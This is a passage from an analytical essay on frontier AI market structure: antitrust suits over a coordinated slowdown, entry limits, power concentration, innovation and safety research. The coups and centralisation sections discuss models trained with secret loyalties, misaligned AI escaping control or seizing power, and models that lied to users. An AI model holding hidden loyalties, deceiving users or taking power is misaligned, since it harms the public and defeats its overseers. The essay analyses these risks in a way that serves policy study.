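The weakest part of the complaint is its claim that the companies made an agreement. Altman promised to admit evaluators, and Lehane described talks about safety, but none of the statements that Stan reports specifies a speed, a date or a model that any company agreed to hold back. A court might still infer an agreement because executives publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, since competitors can break section 1 without a written contract. But companies may reach the same opinion separately, and saying so in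 public is not in itself an agreement.

Harm will be difficult to prove too. The plaintiffs say their subscriptions lost value because the companies slowed down, yet they sued only six days after the essay appeared. In October and November, Google and Anthropic then each released a model that took first place on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI did pause some training after the Hugging Face attack, but it had its own reason to do so and needed no agreement.

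SpaceXAI asked the judge to separate the claims against it from those against the other three companies. It also invoked arbitration, a private procedure that many companies' terms of use require in place of a lawsuit. The plaintiffs opposed this on October 27 (Koenig, 2026). By November 16 the judge had refused to separate the claims, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), so SpaceXAI remained in the same case as the others. The case was still only a proposed class action, and the ruling didn't decide whether the companies had made an unlawful agreement.

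On November 12 four nonprofits asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models (Tom's Guide, *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*). They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's property, including their computers. Four of the five companies are also being sued for allegedly slowing down together. If the nonprofits won, the companies could stop without an antitrust problem, because they would be obeying a court.

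### Would a slowdown keep newcomers out?

Amodei asked for a slower pace and didn't mention reducing the number of developers, but his critics said a slowdown would hurt newcomers just as much as a reduction would. Whether it would depends on who has to slow down.

If only the leaders slow down, newcomers benefit because the frontier advances more slowly. In the earlier example, open-weight developers four months behind kept the frontier's old pace and caught up with half-speed leaders in eight months. If the open-weight developers slowed to three-quarters of that pace because they learn from the leaders' models, catching up would take 4/(0.75 − 0.5) = 16 months. The slowdown would still help them unless they depended on the leaders so heavily that they slowed down just as much.

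A slowdown would also save followers money. If the cost of matching a given model halves every eight months, as in the earlier example, a six-week delay makes the leaders' latest model about 11 per cent cheaper to match by the time they replace it. Townhall claims that the gap between the best closed models and Meta's open ones, which it puts at about four months, would close by itself if the government did not interfere. Epoch AI's estimate gives little support to this, since open-weight models had trailed by about four months on average since January. A steady gap means that followers are moving as fast as the leaders, and a slowdown by the leaders is one of the few things that would let followers close it.

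A cartel that wanted to protect its members would be unlikely to choose such an agreement. But Amodei also promised that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and he can keep that promise only if followers slow down too. He wanted to slow American followers with regulation that covers every frontier company, and Chinese ones by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment. He repeated the call to block shipments in November, when he published principles for legislation. The critics have a much stronger argument against this version of the plan.

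Its effect on followers still depends on the rule. Suppose that a leader scores 100 on some measure of capability and gains 2 points a month. A follower scores 90 and gains 4 points a month, because copying is easier than inventing. Each rule below changes how soon the follower draws level:

| Rule | When the follower catches up |
|---|---|
| No limit | After 5 months |
| Only the leader must slow to 1 point a month | After about 3 months |
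| Nobody may go above 100 | After 2.5 months |
| Everyone above 100 may gain at most 1 point a month | Never, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2.5 |
| Everyone may gain at most 1 point a month | Never, and the gap stays at 10 points |

A capability ceiling, like the one in the third row, helps newcomers because it lets more developers reach the frontier, the opposite of what an entry limit does. A uniform speed limit, as in the last row, preserves the current ranking, which benefits the leading company most. Amodei's phrase about limits on the rate of unchecked progress could describe either of these rules or the one in the fourth row. He also suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which would probably restrict the leaders most, since their models are the most useful for AI research.

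The cost of compliance could also keep newcomers out. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. That would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, but 40 per cent for one at $500 million, where California's heaviest duties begin. A smaller developer would presumably need fewer evaluators and pay much less, and no law requires a contract of this size. But newcomers should worry about this kind of cost if the first companies to accept evaluators set the standard for everyone else.

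A regulator could exclude newcomers without any written limit on the number of developers. Townhall notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines for 40 years, never approved a new airline for the main long-distance routes. An AI agency that had to approve each large training run could also end up routinely refusing newcomers, particularly if it judged them by tests that existing developers had helped design.

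Anthropic's behaviour gives mixed evidence about its motives. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf thinks it was winning the race, so it would have benefited from freezing the ranking. But it slowed down alone, postponing the first large stage of training for its next model from November to January. Anthropic led the Intelligence Index in November, so it was giving up some of its lead for safety, as the leader does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. It needed no waiver to do this, but the delay of about six weeks was far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

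The same model suggests why people who worry about races might not want the rules that most help newcomers. If nobody may go above a ceiling, several developers will have reached it by the time the government raises it, and none will have a lead it can use to take precautions. A safety advocate could therefore support a speed limit that keeps the followers behind, for much the same reason that Ferguson would oppose it.

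## Would a small number of developers hold too much power?

A rule that keeps followers behind gives the leading developer time, but the leader could use that time to gain power over customers, competitors and eventually governments instead of improving safety. This worry has led some researchers to oppose a single project, although the race models support having one.

### One project or several

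Forethought published the fullest comparison in December 2024 and updated it in March 2025. In it, Davidson and Hadshar compare a world with several Western developers, by which they roughly mean American ones, with a world in which the US government has merged them or closed all but the leader. They call development centralised only if a single project trains new models from scratch, so even a strict regulator that had to approve every large training run wouldn't count as centralisation.

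A merger would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and governments could restrain several companies through regulation without a merger. Competition can also improve safety, which Davidson and Hadshar call a "race to the top". Companies have reason to scrutinise their rivals' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

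That last condition is hard to meet. In the discussion under the essay, one critic saw no race to the top, since most published safety research had no direct use in products. The critic later noted that several companies had released models that lied to users, and that many people, including the critic, switched to them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this was some evidence against relying on customers, but doubted that a typical government project would do much better.

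The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips should speed up American development, and a longer lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage. Davidson and Hadshar give several reasons why this might fail:

- China might merge its own developers in response, and might do it faster.
- A merged American project would probably be more bureaucratic, and it might have fewer new ideas.
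- China might try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan.
- If the government merged the companies in order to beat China, it would find a pause politically difficult even with a long lead.

Suppose the American lead is seven months. A merger saves American developers three months, but a Chinese merger saves Chinese developers four, so the lead shrinks to six months. In the earlier example based on the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where dropping all precautions saves ten months, the leader's risk of disaster would rise from 30 to 40 per cent. The numbers of months are invented, but the example shows how a merger that works as planned could still increase the danger.

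One commenter objected that the government might merge the companies to make AI safe, which would alarm China less. The reply was that this seemed much less likely, given how much American politicians already talked about beating China. A cap of three or four American licences would send a much weaker signal than a merger, but it wouldn't pool any chips.

### Is one project easier to protect from theft?

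Whoever steals a model's parameters can run the model without its developer's safeguards and without paying for its training. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and could call on the US government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and China might start serious attacks sooner, before the defences were ready. A very large project could even be easier to penetrate. The essay describes a case in which three companies with 100 employees each become a national project with 1,000, which gives spies more people to approach.

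A commenter gave a numerical argument for merging projects. If hackers have a 50 per cent chance of breaking into a single project, they might have only a 33 per cent chance against each of three, because they would have to divide their effort. Their chance of breaking into at least one would still be 1 − 0.67³, or 70 per cent. By the same calculation, three projects are as safe as one only if the chance against each is about 21 per cent, and nine projects only if it is about 7 per cent.

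These calculations assume that break-ins are independent and that every project holds an equally valuable model. A thief gains less by stealing from a developer that is a year behind, so keeping out a weak ninth company would improve security less than calculated. The formula fits close rivals best, because the least careful company can lose a model as good as everyone else's.

Davidson and Hadshar agree that a single project would probably be more secure, but think the question is whether several projects could be secure enough. One of them expected the US government to be able to protect two to five projects at level 4, and maybe level 5, on the research organisation RAND's five-level security scale. Level 5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. If that estimate is right, security is a reason to have about five frontier developers instead of nine, but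 only a weak reason to go down to one.

A merger might also protect model parameters better against some thieves than others. Criminals and smaller states would find the parameters harder to steal and would have no special new reason to try, but China might try harder because the United States had merged its developers.

### How could a developer turn a lead into lasting power?

Economic power is still fairly dispersed. No country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1 per cent, according to *Extreme power concentration* by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Frontier developers could change this in several ways, some of which don't require a monopoly.

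**Control of AI labour.** A company that wants to grow today has to hire people, who can refuse, resign or talk to journalists. If AI systems did the same work, their developer would decide who could use them. 80,000 Hours reports a common belief that the leading projects will be able to run millions of superintelligent systems within a decade. A sole developer could keep the best systems for itself, whereas competing developers would be under pressure to sell access to theirs.

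Even if three or four developers shared this power, each would still have a lot of it. If AI services grew to 8 per cent of world output, four equal developers would take 2 per cent each, at least twice as much as any company earns today.

A commenter wondered whether several developers might all keep their best models to themselves without agreeing to do so. In the commenter's example, it costs $10 million to start selling a model, and a company makes $100 million if it is the only seller. If several companies sell, the price falls to the cost of running the model and each loses its $10 million. Each might therefore wait for the others. The commenter concluded that this was unlikely, partly because markets rarely leave a service unsold when one company could profit from it.

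**Monopoly prices and lobbying.** One of the essay's two authors expected a monopolist to sell older models at a large mark-up and keep the newest to strengthen its position. With no rival employers, it could also push down AI researchers' wages. Its profits could pay for lobbying, advertising or shares in media companies, and Davidson and Hadshar suggest banning a single project from all three.

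Companies need a monopoly or a cartel to keep prices high, but not to gain political influence. Several rich companies can campaign for the same law, and the Supreme Court's railroad decision protects them when they do it together. Rivals sometimes disagree in public, though, as Meta did over slowing down in September 2026, so politicians would at least hear from more than one side.

A government that runs its army and its offices on one developer's models can't easily punish that developer. With three suppliers, it could move its contracts, although moving an army to new software might take years. Developers can also come to depend on the government. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a president can pay close attention to only a few projects. The fewer projects there are, the more closely each is likely to work with the government, until the government and the developers no longer check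 each other.

Automation also makes it easier to take over the company. A government that seizes an ordinary firm needs its employees to keep working, but a highly automated firm might run without them. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how a regulator that forces its way into AI development could become the new centre of power. A developer that feared this might seize power first, believing it was protecting the public.

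### AI-assisted coups

The most extreme danger is that a small group uses AI to take over a country. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least not to resist. *AI-enabled coups*, a Forethought report from 2025, describes how AI could remove that obstacle. It has three main concerns:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader instead of the law.
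- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at a developer could train models to favour a particular person or group without anyone noticing. The models might later work throughout the government and help to train their successors.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have sole use of the strongest abilities in hacking, weapons design or planning.

The risk of a head of state obtaining AI that is openly loyal to them hardly depends on the number of developers. They need only one willing supplier, and might find one more easily among four companies than by pressing a single company that refuses.

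Davidson and Hadshar think secret loyalties would be easier to hide in a single project, because fewer outsiders would have the expertise to find them. A rival that exposed one could also win the government's contracts. But they concede that fierce competition could give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would catch a secret loyalty. Buying from several developers would be a more reliable safeguard, because a loyalty planted at one company would affect only part of the army.

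Exclusive access to a capability depends on the size of a developer's lead, so one developer far ahead of eight others can have it, but four at the same level can't. Anthropic had close competitors when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, connects that model with a coup route that Forethought had identified, in which armies come to rely on fully autonomous weapons. A group with a strong enough hacking model could then disable some of those weapons, take control of others and settle a constitutional crisis in its favor. Past coups have succeeded with few troops and good timing, as long as other forces didn't step in.

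In models of AI races, a long lead lets a developer be careful. It also gives the developer exclusive access to its best AI models, which complicates the safety argument. Davidson and Hadshar would require a leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. Such rules would limit what a developer could do with a lead, partly by shortening it, which would also leave less time for precautions.

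### The verdict against a single project

Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralisation would probably do more harm than good. They think it would create an extreme concentration of power, with little safety benefit, because regulation could restrain the American companies even without a merger and China would respond to one. Rules could require a single project to sell its services and make its risk analyses public. But the project could drop those rules once it was powerful enough, whereas companies in a competitive market have to sell to survive.

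Davidson and Hadshar hold this view tentatively, and could be wrong if the government couldn't secure several projects, if regulation failed to slow the American race, or if China had too few chips to speed up. They also put the risk of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. One commenter thought the conclusion depended on that number, because if AI is likely to escape human control, the quality of the leading project matters more than how many others are close behind. Davidson and Hadshar's side replied that even then a merger might make things worse by intensifying the race with China.

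They also deny that a single project is inevitable. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. They think how well projects are governed matters more than how many there are. The essay therefore gives only weak support for leaving today's market alone, because several unregulated developers could be worse than one accountable project.

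### Does each additional project mean another gamble?

In the strongest reply in the discussion, which doesn't depend on racing, a commenter compares building AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are aligned AIs and others are misaligned. Each project draws at least once, so more projects make it more likely that somebody draws a misaligned AI. The commenter thinks one misaligned AI would do more harm than an aligned one could prevent, because destroying is easier than protecting. On this view, an aligned AI wouldn't help much even if it arrived three months before a misaligned one.

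Suppose each project has a 5 per cent chance of building a catastrophically misaligned AI. The chance that at least one does is 5 per cent for one project, 14 per cent for three and 37 per cent for nine. Removing one of nine projects lowers the risk by about three percentage points, and removing one of two lowers it by about five. In the race models, by contrast, most of the benefit comes from removing the last few rivals. If the urn argument is right, even a modest entry limit would be worth having.

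The calculation assumes that the draws are independent. Frontier developers train their models in similar ways, so a flaw in the shared method could ruin all of their models or none, and the ninth developer would add little risk. The number of draws also depends on how many models each company trains. A sole developer that trained ten new models without proper checks would make ten draws, so the commenter wants somebody to inspect each model before anyone trains the next.

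Hadshar answered that more projects mean more attempts at alignment, at least when going from one to two or three. A misaligned AI would also be more dangerous as the only powerful system than alongside powerful aligned ones. Davidson added that one good project could save the rest by finding a method that works or producing convincing evidence of danger. Davidson would prefer five projects, two of which have solved alignment, to a single project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it.

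In that comparison, two of the five projects certainly have a solution and three certainly don't, while a single project has a 60 per cent chance of not having one. The two sides differ over whether the two successful projects could protect everyone from the other three, or persuade them to copy the solution. Five projects are better if they could, but one is better if a single failure is enough for a catastrophe. Davidson thought protection would work for the next few years but might stop working once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

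The critic doubted that companies would hand valuable methods to competitors, and noted that some developers had not even published a safety policy. Davidson later became more worried about racing and concluded that two projects are probably better than either one or six. Nobody in the exchange calculated this, but it is still the clearest statement from an opponent of centralisation that there can be too many developers.

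80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends distributing powerful capabilities among many organisations so that no small group can dominate, but warns that this also carries risks. A model that helps several companies check one another may also help one of their customers build a weapon.

### Would a few rivals keep one another in check?

Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* that rivals matter even if every developer means well, because a dominant project would be like the ring in Tolkien's novels, which corrupts whoever holds it. People and companies behave decently partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. Someone with enough power no longer feels this pressure, hears less criticism and finds it easier to excuse small wrongs. Such a position also attracts people who want power for its own sake.

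Even if such a ruler were kind, everyone else would depend on the ruler's goodwill, which Cotton-Barratt considers bad in itself. The essay is deliberately one-sided, but Cotton-Barratt grants that a single project might be unavoidable or the best option.

Cotton-Barratt thinks that having three developers would remove quite a lot of the concern about concentrated power, unless the three colluded. They would compete to sell their services, so the rest of the world would grow stronger and could demand proof that the systems had no hidden loyalties. If one developer abused its position, the others could punish it.

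Collusion is a serious problem for supporters of an entry limit. They want few developers partly because a small group can keep an agreement, and cartel theory suggests that three could. But a group that can agree to test its models carefully can also agree to charge high prices or ignore one another's abuses. Supporters can't both count on developers to cooperate on safety and assume they will always expose each other, so outside evaluators and courts would still have to watch them.

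Three companies may also answer to very few people. Special classes of shares give the founders of Meta and of Google's parent company, Alphabet, a majority of the votes. In its 2026 note on world government, Forethought warns that a company's AGI would by default serve either its chief executive or its largest shareholders. A chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it.

Forethought argues that democracy is the best system yet tried for governing political power, and that company boards were never designed for that purpose. A coalition of democracies would add a safeguard, since the other members could resist if one government became authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because AGI might let a country multiply its population with digital citizens. The coalition would also renegotiate its rules after a set number of years, as the countries behind the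 satellite organisation Intelsat did.

But the note also explains why a private project is the least likely to end up ruling the world. A government has more force than any company on its territory and can monitor the company and step in. Nobody inside the country has that power over the government's own project, although other states could still threaten it. A public project therefore has better formal rules but fewer outsiders who can enforce them. A public project also depends on who is in office. One commenter gave up writing a similar analysis because a project launched under President Trump would, in the commenter's view, go to someone who didn't understand the dangers.

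*Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* separates developing models, supplying AI services and controlling how people use them. It describes development as clearly concentrated and the supply of services as increasingly so, but suggests that the many users still have substantial control. This is a fair description of a market where anyone can buy access to nearly the best model and direct it as they like. Users would lose much of that control if developers kept their best models to themselves or built models with hidden loyalties, and a cap on entry would leave users with fewer alternatives.

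People who accept all of this may still disagree about how bad a human dictatorship would be compared with AI escaping human control. One participant in the discussion under *AI-enabled coups* considered the case where a human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A measure that lowered the risk of a coup by five percentage points but raised the risk of an AI takeover by one would then do twice as much harm as good. Some measures, such as compulsory audits, could reduce both risks.

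Another comment on *AI-enabled coups* suggests that a human coup could lead to an AI takeover. People who seize power with AI have to trust it with weapons and institutions, and they can't easily use human staff to supervise it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself, so even someone who worries only about AI takeover has a reason to fear a developer strong enough to attempt a coup.

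## Would fewer developers slow useful innovation and safety research?

Economists expect competition to produce better products, so a common objection to an entry limit is that it would slow innovation. People who think AI is advancing too fast may count that as a benefit, but that depends on what slows down. Capability research makes models able to do more, while safety research makes them easier to control and shows what they might do. Useful applications are the products and services that companies build with the models. Supporters of an entry limit would welcome one that slowed only capability research, but it would defeat their purpose if it slowed only safety research.

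### Two old arguments about monopoly

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the invention replaces a product the monopolist already sells. Suppose a sole developer earns $6 billion a year from its current model and could earn $10 billion from a better one. The better model would add only $4 billion a year to its earnings, whereas a newcomer that took over the market would gain the full $10 billion. If the better model cost the equivalent of $7 billion a year to build, only the newcomer would build it.

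The monopolist's reluctance disappears if the newcomer is free to enter. The monopolist then has to compare earning $10 billion with earning nothing, and the $7 billion becomes worth paying. An entry limit removes the threat from newcomers. With nine licensed developers, each would still face that threat from the other eight, so Arrow's argument applies mainly to a limit of one or two.

Joseph Schumpeter had argued the opposite in 1942. Large companies with secure profits can pay for research that small ones can't afford, and the hope of such profits makes companies invest. Patents work the same way, rewarding inventors with a temporary monopoly.

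*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) gives a history of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, that fits both arguments. The monopoly's profits paid for basic research that led to semiconductors, lasers and solar cells. But AT&T kept other inventions off the market, including the answering machine and the speakerphone, because it feared they would hurt its business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement forced it to license more than 7,800 patents for free, and follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15 per cent.

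A company can also shelve an invention by buying the company developing it. The economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma found that drug projects were less likely to continue after a company with a competing product bought them, especially if the buyer faced little competition. They estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in their data were "killer acquisitions", which the buyer made to end the project. The share is small, but the finding suggests that a frontier developer with few rivals might buy a start-up whose safer design threatened its own models and then drop the design.

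### Does innovation peak somewhere in between?

If both arguments are partly right, innovation should be highest at some moderate level of competition. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, looked for this pattern in 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994. They counted the patents of 311 listed companies, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. They measured competition, c, as 1 minus the industry's average profit margin after deducting the cost of capital, so a value of 1 means perfect competition, with no profit above costs.

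They found an inverted U, with patenting first rising and then falling as competition increases. In their preferred estimate, the number of patents is proportional to exp(387.46c − 204.55c²), which is highest when c is about 0.95. This corresponds to a profit margin of about 5 per cent, close to the median in the data. The formula gives 36 per cent fewer patents than at this peak when the margin is 10 per cent, and 44 per cent fewer when it is zero.

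Innovation can itself reduce competition, since a successful inventor may drive out its rivals. To account for this, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition that came from government policy, such as privatisations and the European single market, and the curve hardly changed. When they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, the curve had the same shape, but they had too little data for a statistically significant result.

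They explain the curve with two effects. Companies at a similar technical level innovate to escape competition, because a small improvement lets them earn much more than their rivals. Competition discourages companies that are far behind, since they would earn little even after catching up. The first effect dominates when competition is weak and the second when it is strong.

Griffith and Van Reenen's survey of this research, *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, gives the inverted U a central place, but the curve can't be used to work out the right number of companies. Aghion and colleagues deliberately avoided measuring competition by market share, because many British companies sold abroad. In 2006 Tingvall and Poldahl tested the idea on individual companies and found an inverted U when they measured competition by market concentration, but not by profit margins.

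It is also hard to say where frontier AI lies on the curve. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a revision of their earlier study, describes a market of near equals. In November 2024, user ratings implied that OpenAI's best model would beat Google's in only 55 per cent of direct comparisons. Rivalry among companies this close should speed up capability research, as it does in the race models. But Korinek and Vipra also report that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Margins that thin would put the industry past the peak, where weakening competition increases innovation. In that case, an entry limit that raised profits could speed up the research it was meant to slow.

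Goldstein and Salib think today's concentration might be near the best level for innovation, because the leaders earn extra profits only until followers catch up. They credit this idea of a "sweet spot" to a 1990 paper by Aghion and Peter Howitt, although Aghion and colleagues wrote in 2005 that they knew of no earlier model that predicted an inverted U. Goldstein and Salib also sketch a future in which the four leading developers have margins of only 1 per cent. On the British curve, that would mean about 31 per cent fewer patents than at the peak, so the two predictions don't fit together well. (A curve for British industry before 1995 may of course be a poor guide to either.)

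### Could the market end up with one developer anyway?

Frontier AI could be a natural monopoly, since training a model is expensive but producing each answer is cheap. Goldstein and Salib illustrate the problem with a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If a second factory competed with it, the price would fall to the cost of making one more ball, and neither owner would recover the cost of building their factory.

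Korinek and Vipra add that one model can serve many industries, so a developer can spread the cost of training across them. They cite Ben Cottier's 2023 finding that spending on computing power for the largest models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. As training costs rise, the number of developers that a market of a given size can support falls quickly. But the market is growing too, and they could not tell whether it or the cost of training would grow faster.

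Goldstein and Salib compare a training cost of $1 billion with revenue of over $10 billion and running costs of about $5 billion. If these were the figures for a whole market, the remaining $5 billion would pay to train five such models. The table shows how many it would pay for if training costs kept growing by a factor of 3.09 a year.

| Years from now | Remaining revenue doubles each year | Remaining revenue triples each year |
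|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 4.6 |

This leaves out salaries, experiments and failed training runs, which would lower all the numbers.

Some smaller developers have already given up competing at the frontier. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs played an important part. The deals reduced the number of independent developers without a formal merger, though they don't look much like killer acquisitions, since the buyers seem to have wanted the staff.

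Overall, though, the field has grown. By November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of all others a year earlier. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and in July 2026 six developers scored above 50 on the Intelligence Index. Goldstein and Salib explain this growth by comparing it to railways, where a second line could soon have competed with the first if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months. They also expect users to keep paying for several models, because one may write better code while another is more pleasant to talk to.

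Korinek and Vipra doubt that having more users gives a developer much of an advantage, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. They see a stronger force towards monopoly in what they call an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with better internal models can use them to build the next ones faster, and if progress doesn't become much harder, its lead keeps growing. A few months' lead might then become permanent, whatever the cost of training.

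If this loop is weak, the number of developers will probably not fall much on its own, and an entry limit would have a real effect on research.

### Would capability research slow down?

A limit would probably have slowed useful innovation in the past. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google was the obvious candidate for an AI monopoly in 2017. It had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had far more money and computing power than any start-up. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. If a government had closed the field to Google's competitors that year, large language models would probably have arrived later.

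Corrigan reports that large companies spend more on research but tend to improve existing products, while small ones more often produce something that disrupts the market. This evidence suggests that a cap on licences would mainly prevent disruptive innovations. Established developers would still build larger versions of their existing models, which may themselves be dangerous.

A merger is different, because it also pools computing power. According to Korinek and Vipra, the computing power used for the largest models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. If three equal developers combined theirs, one training run could be three times as large. At the usual growth rate, the industry would reach that size about nine months early (log 3/log 4.1 = 0.78 years). A merged developer might choose not to use this power, but it would be tempted to, particularly with a foreign rival close behind.

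For safety, the question is whether dangerous capabilities arrive before the means to control them. Suppose that at the current pace, developers will reach a dangerous capability in 24 months, while safety researchers need 36 months to prepare for it. An entry limit could have these effects:

- If it slows both kinds of research by 20 per cent, they take 30 and 45 months. Safety is then 15 months late instead of 12.
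- If it slows capability research by 40 per cent and leaves safety research alone, they take 40 and 36 months. Safety is ready with four months to spare.
- If it slows capability research by 40 per cent and safety research by 10 per cent, both take 40 months.

Slowing innovation across the board does nothing for safety, and a small loss of safety research can cancel the benefit of a large slowdown in capabilities. Safety and capabilities research are also hard to separate, because researchers learn how to control strong models partly by studying them. For this reason, Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have been premature.

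### What would happen to safety research?

The best economic argument for fewer developers is that safety research often benefits all of them. Say a method for detecting deceptive models costs $2 billion to develop and would save the industry $9 billion by preventing an accident. If the method can't be kept secret, each of nine equal developers gains only $1 billion, and none of them will pay for it alone. Each of four would gain $2.25 billion, so any one of them would have a reason to pay. A sole developer would gain all $9 billion. (The nine could share the cost, but each would prefer the others to pay.)

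Merging developers could also reduce secrecy, because a merged project would have no rivals inside it to hide findings from. Korinek and Vipra say that most developers shared their findings quite freely until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that fierce competition then ended this. They were writing about model designs, but a developer that guards its designs may also withhold safety results that reveal them.

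Customers may instead push developers toward safety, through the race to the top that Davidson and Hadshar describe. In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, Frazier (2026) argues that companies choosing between two equally capable models will consider the risks of each. For example, he says business leaders may adopt xAI's Grok more slowly than some versions of ChatGPT for this reason. But Frazier admits that customers still have far too narrow a range of models to choose from.

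Customers will mostly reward safety that protects them, such as a model that doesn't leak their data or invent facts. They have much less reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to escape its developer's control, since the harm would fall on everyone. Frazier grants that having many frontier developers may make the worst cases, such as loss of control or theft of a model, more likely. He still prefers that risk because he regards stagnation under a few protected companies as certain. His evidence comes from the telegraph and drug industries, neither of which could have caused a catastrophe on the scale that AI safety researchers fear.

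Fewer developers would probably do more research that protects everyone, if they cared about it, and less that wins customers. A sole developer could also suppress bad news, as AT&T suppressed the answering machine. If its researchers found that its main type of model was impossible to control, publishing the result would destroy the value of its product, whereas a rival using a different design would be glad to publish it.

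### What would happen to useful applications?

Most useful applications come from companies that don't train frontier models. These companies need cheap access to good models, which competition has provided so far. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI released seven updates of GPT-4 in less than 20 months and cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92 per cent, often just after a rival had taken the lead.

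Frazier uses the American telegraph to show what can happen without competition. Western Union bought up its rivals, and in the 1880s it charged 38 cents for ten words, while twenty words cost 25 cents in England, so Americans paid about three times as much per word. The company put profit ahead of maintaining and improving its network, and regulators who tried to help sometimes strengthened its position.

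An entry limit at the frontier need not slow useful innovation much, because followers could still sell models a few months behind the leaders'. Applications would then lose only what the newest models add. But those followers are also the developers most likely to undermine a limit. If governments kept them from catching up, customers would lose the cheap alternatives that keep the leaders' prices down.

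The cost of a delay depends on how useful AI turns out to be. Korinek and Vipra put the world economy at $100 trillion and cite forecasts by banks and consultancies that AI may underpin 7 to 10 per cent of it within a decade. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add only 0.07 per cent a year to growth. If the 7 per cent were all extra output and arrived evenly over ten years, delaying everything by a year would cost about $700 billion a year during that decade. By Acemoglu's estimate, it would cost about $70 billion a year.

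Slower innovation would also mean some lives lost, since AI applications can improve safety. Frazier mentions that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, claims its cars are substantially safer than human drivers. A safety advocate who counts slower capability research as a benefit must also count the delay of useful products as a loss.

### Different methods or the same blind spots?

Goldstein and Salib oppose running AI as a regulated monopoly because nobody can predict which research will succeed, and even leading experts disagree deeply. They think the only way to find out is to let many companies "make big bets", most of which will fail. The same applies to safety research, where experts disagree at least as much about what will work.

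Suppose each approach to controlling a powerful model has a 30 per cent chance of success. If n approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. Now suppose that with probability ρ they all succeed or fail together, because they rest on the same assumption, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance that at least one works is then 0.3ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − 0.7ⁿ).

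| Number of approaches | Independent (ρ = 0) | Same fate half the time (ρ = 0.5) | Same fate nine times in ten (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 48% | 34% |
| 5 | 83% | 57% | 35% |
| 9 | 96% | 63% | 37% |

Three independent approaches are slightly better than nine that succeed or fail together half the time. Most of the gain from adding independent approaches comes from the first few. Going from one to three adds 36 percentage points to the chance of success, while going from eight to nine adds less than two. Diversity is therefore a strong argument against a single project but a weak one against a cap of eight or nine developers.

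The table treats one success as enough, which is true only if the other developers adopt the method that works. If a single failure would cause a catastrophe, similarity between developers lowers the risk. In the earlier example, nine developers that each had a 5 per cent chance of building a misaligned AI produced a 37 per cent chance that at least one would. If they all succeeded or failed together half the time, it would be 21 per cent. Similarity therefore reduces both the benefit and the risk of having more developers.

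Nobody knows the value of ρ, but there are signs it is high. Corrigan warns of a "digital monoculture", an industry in which a few developers make nearly identical products with the same vulnerabilities and blind spots. For years, a small group of rich American companies all pursued ever-larger language models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised them with a more efficient method, which Corrigan attributes to American export controls that forced it to economise. DeepSeek's method made models cheaper rather than safer, but it shows that a handful of competitors can all overlook the same thing.

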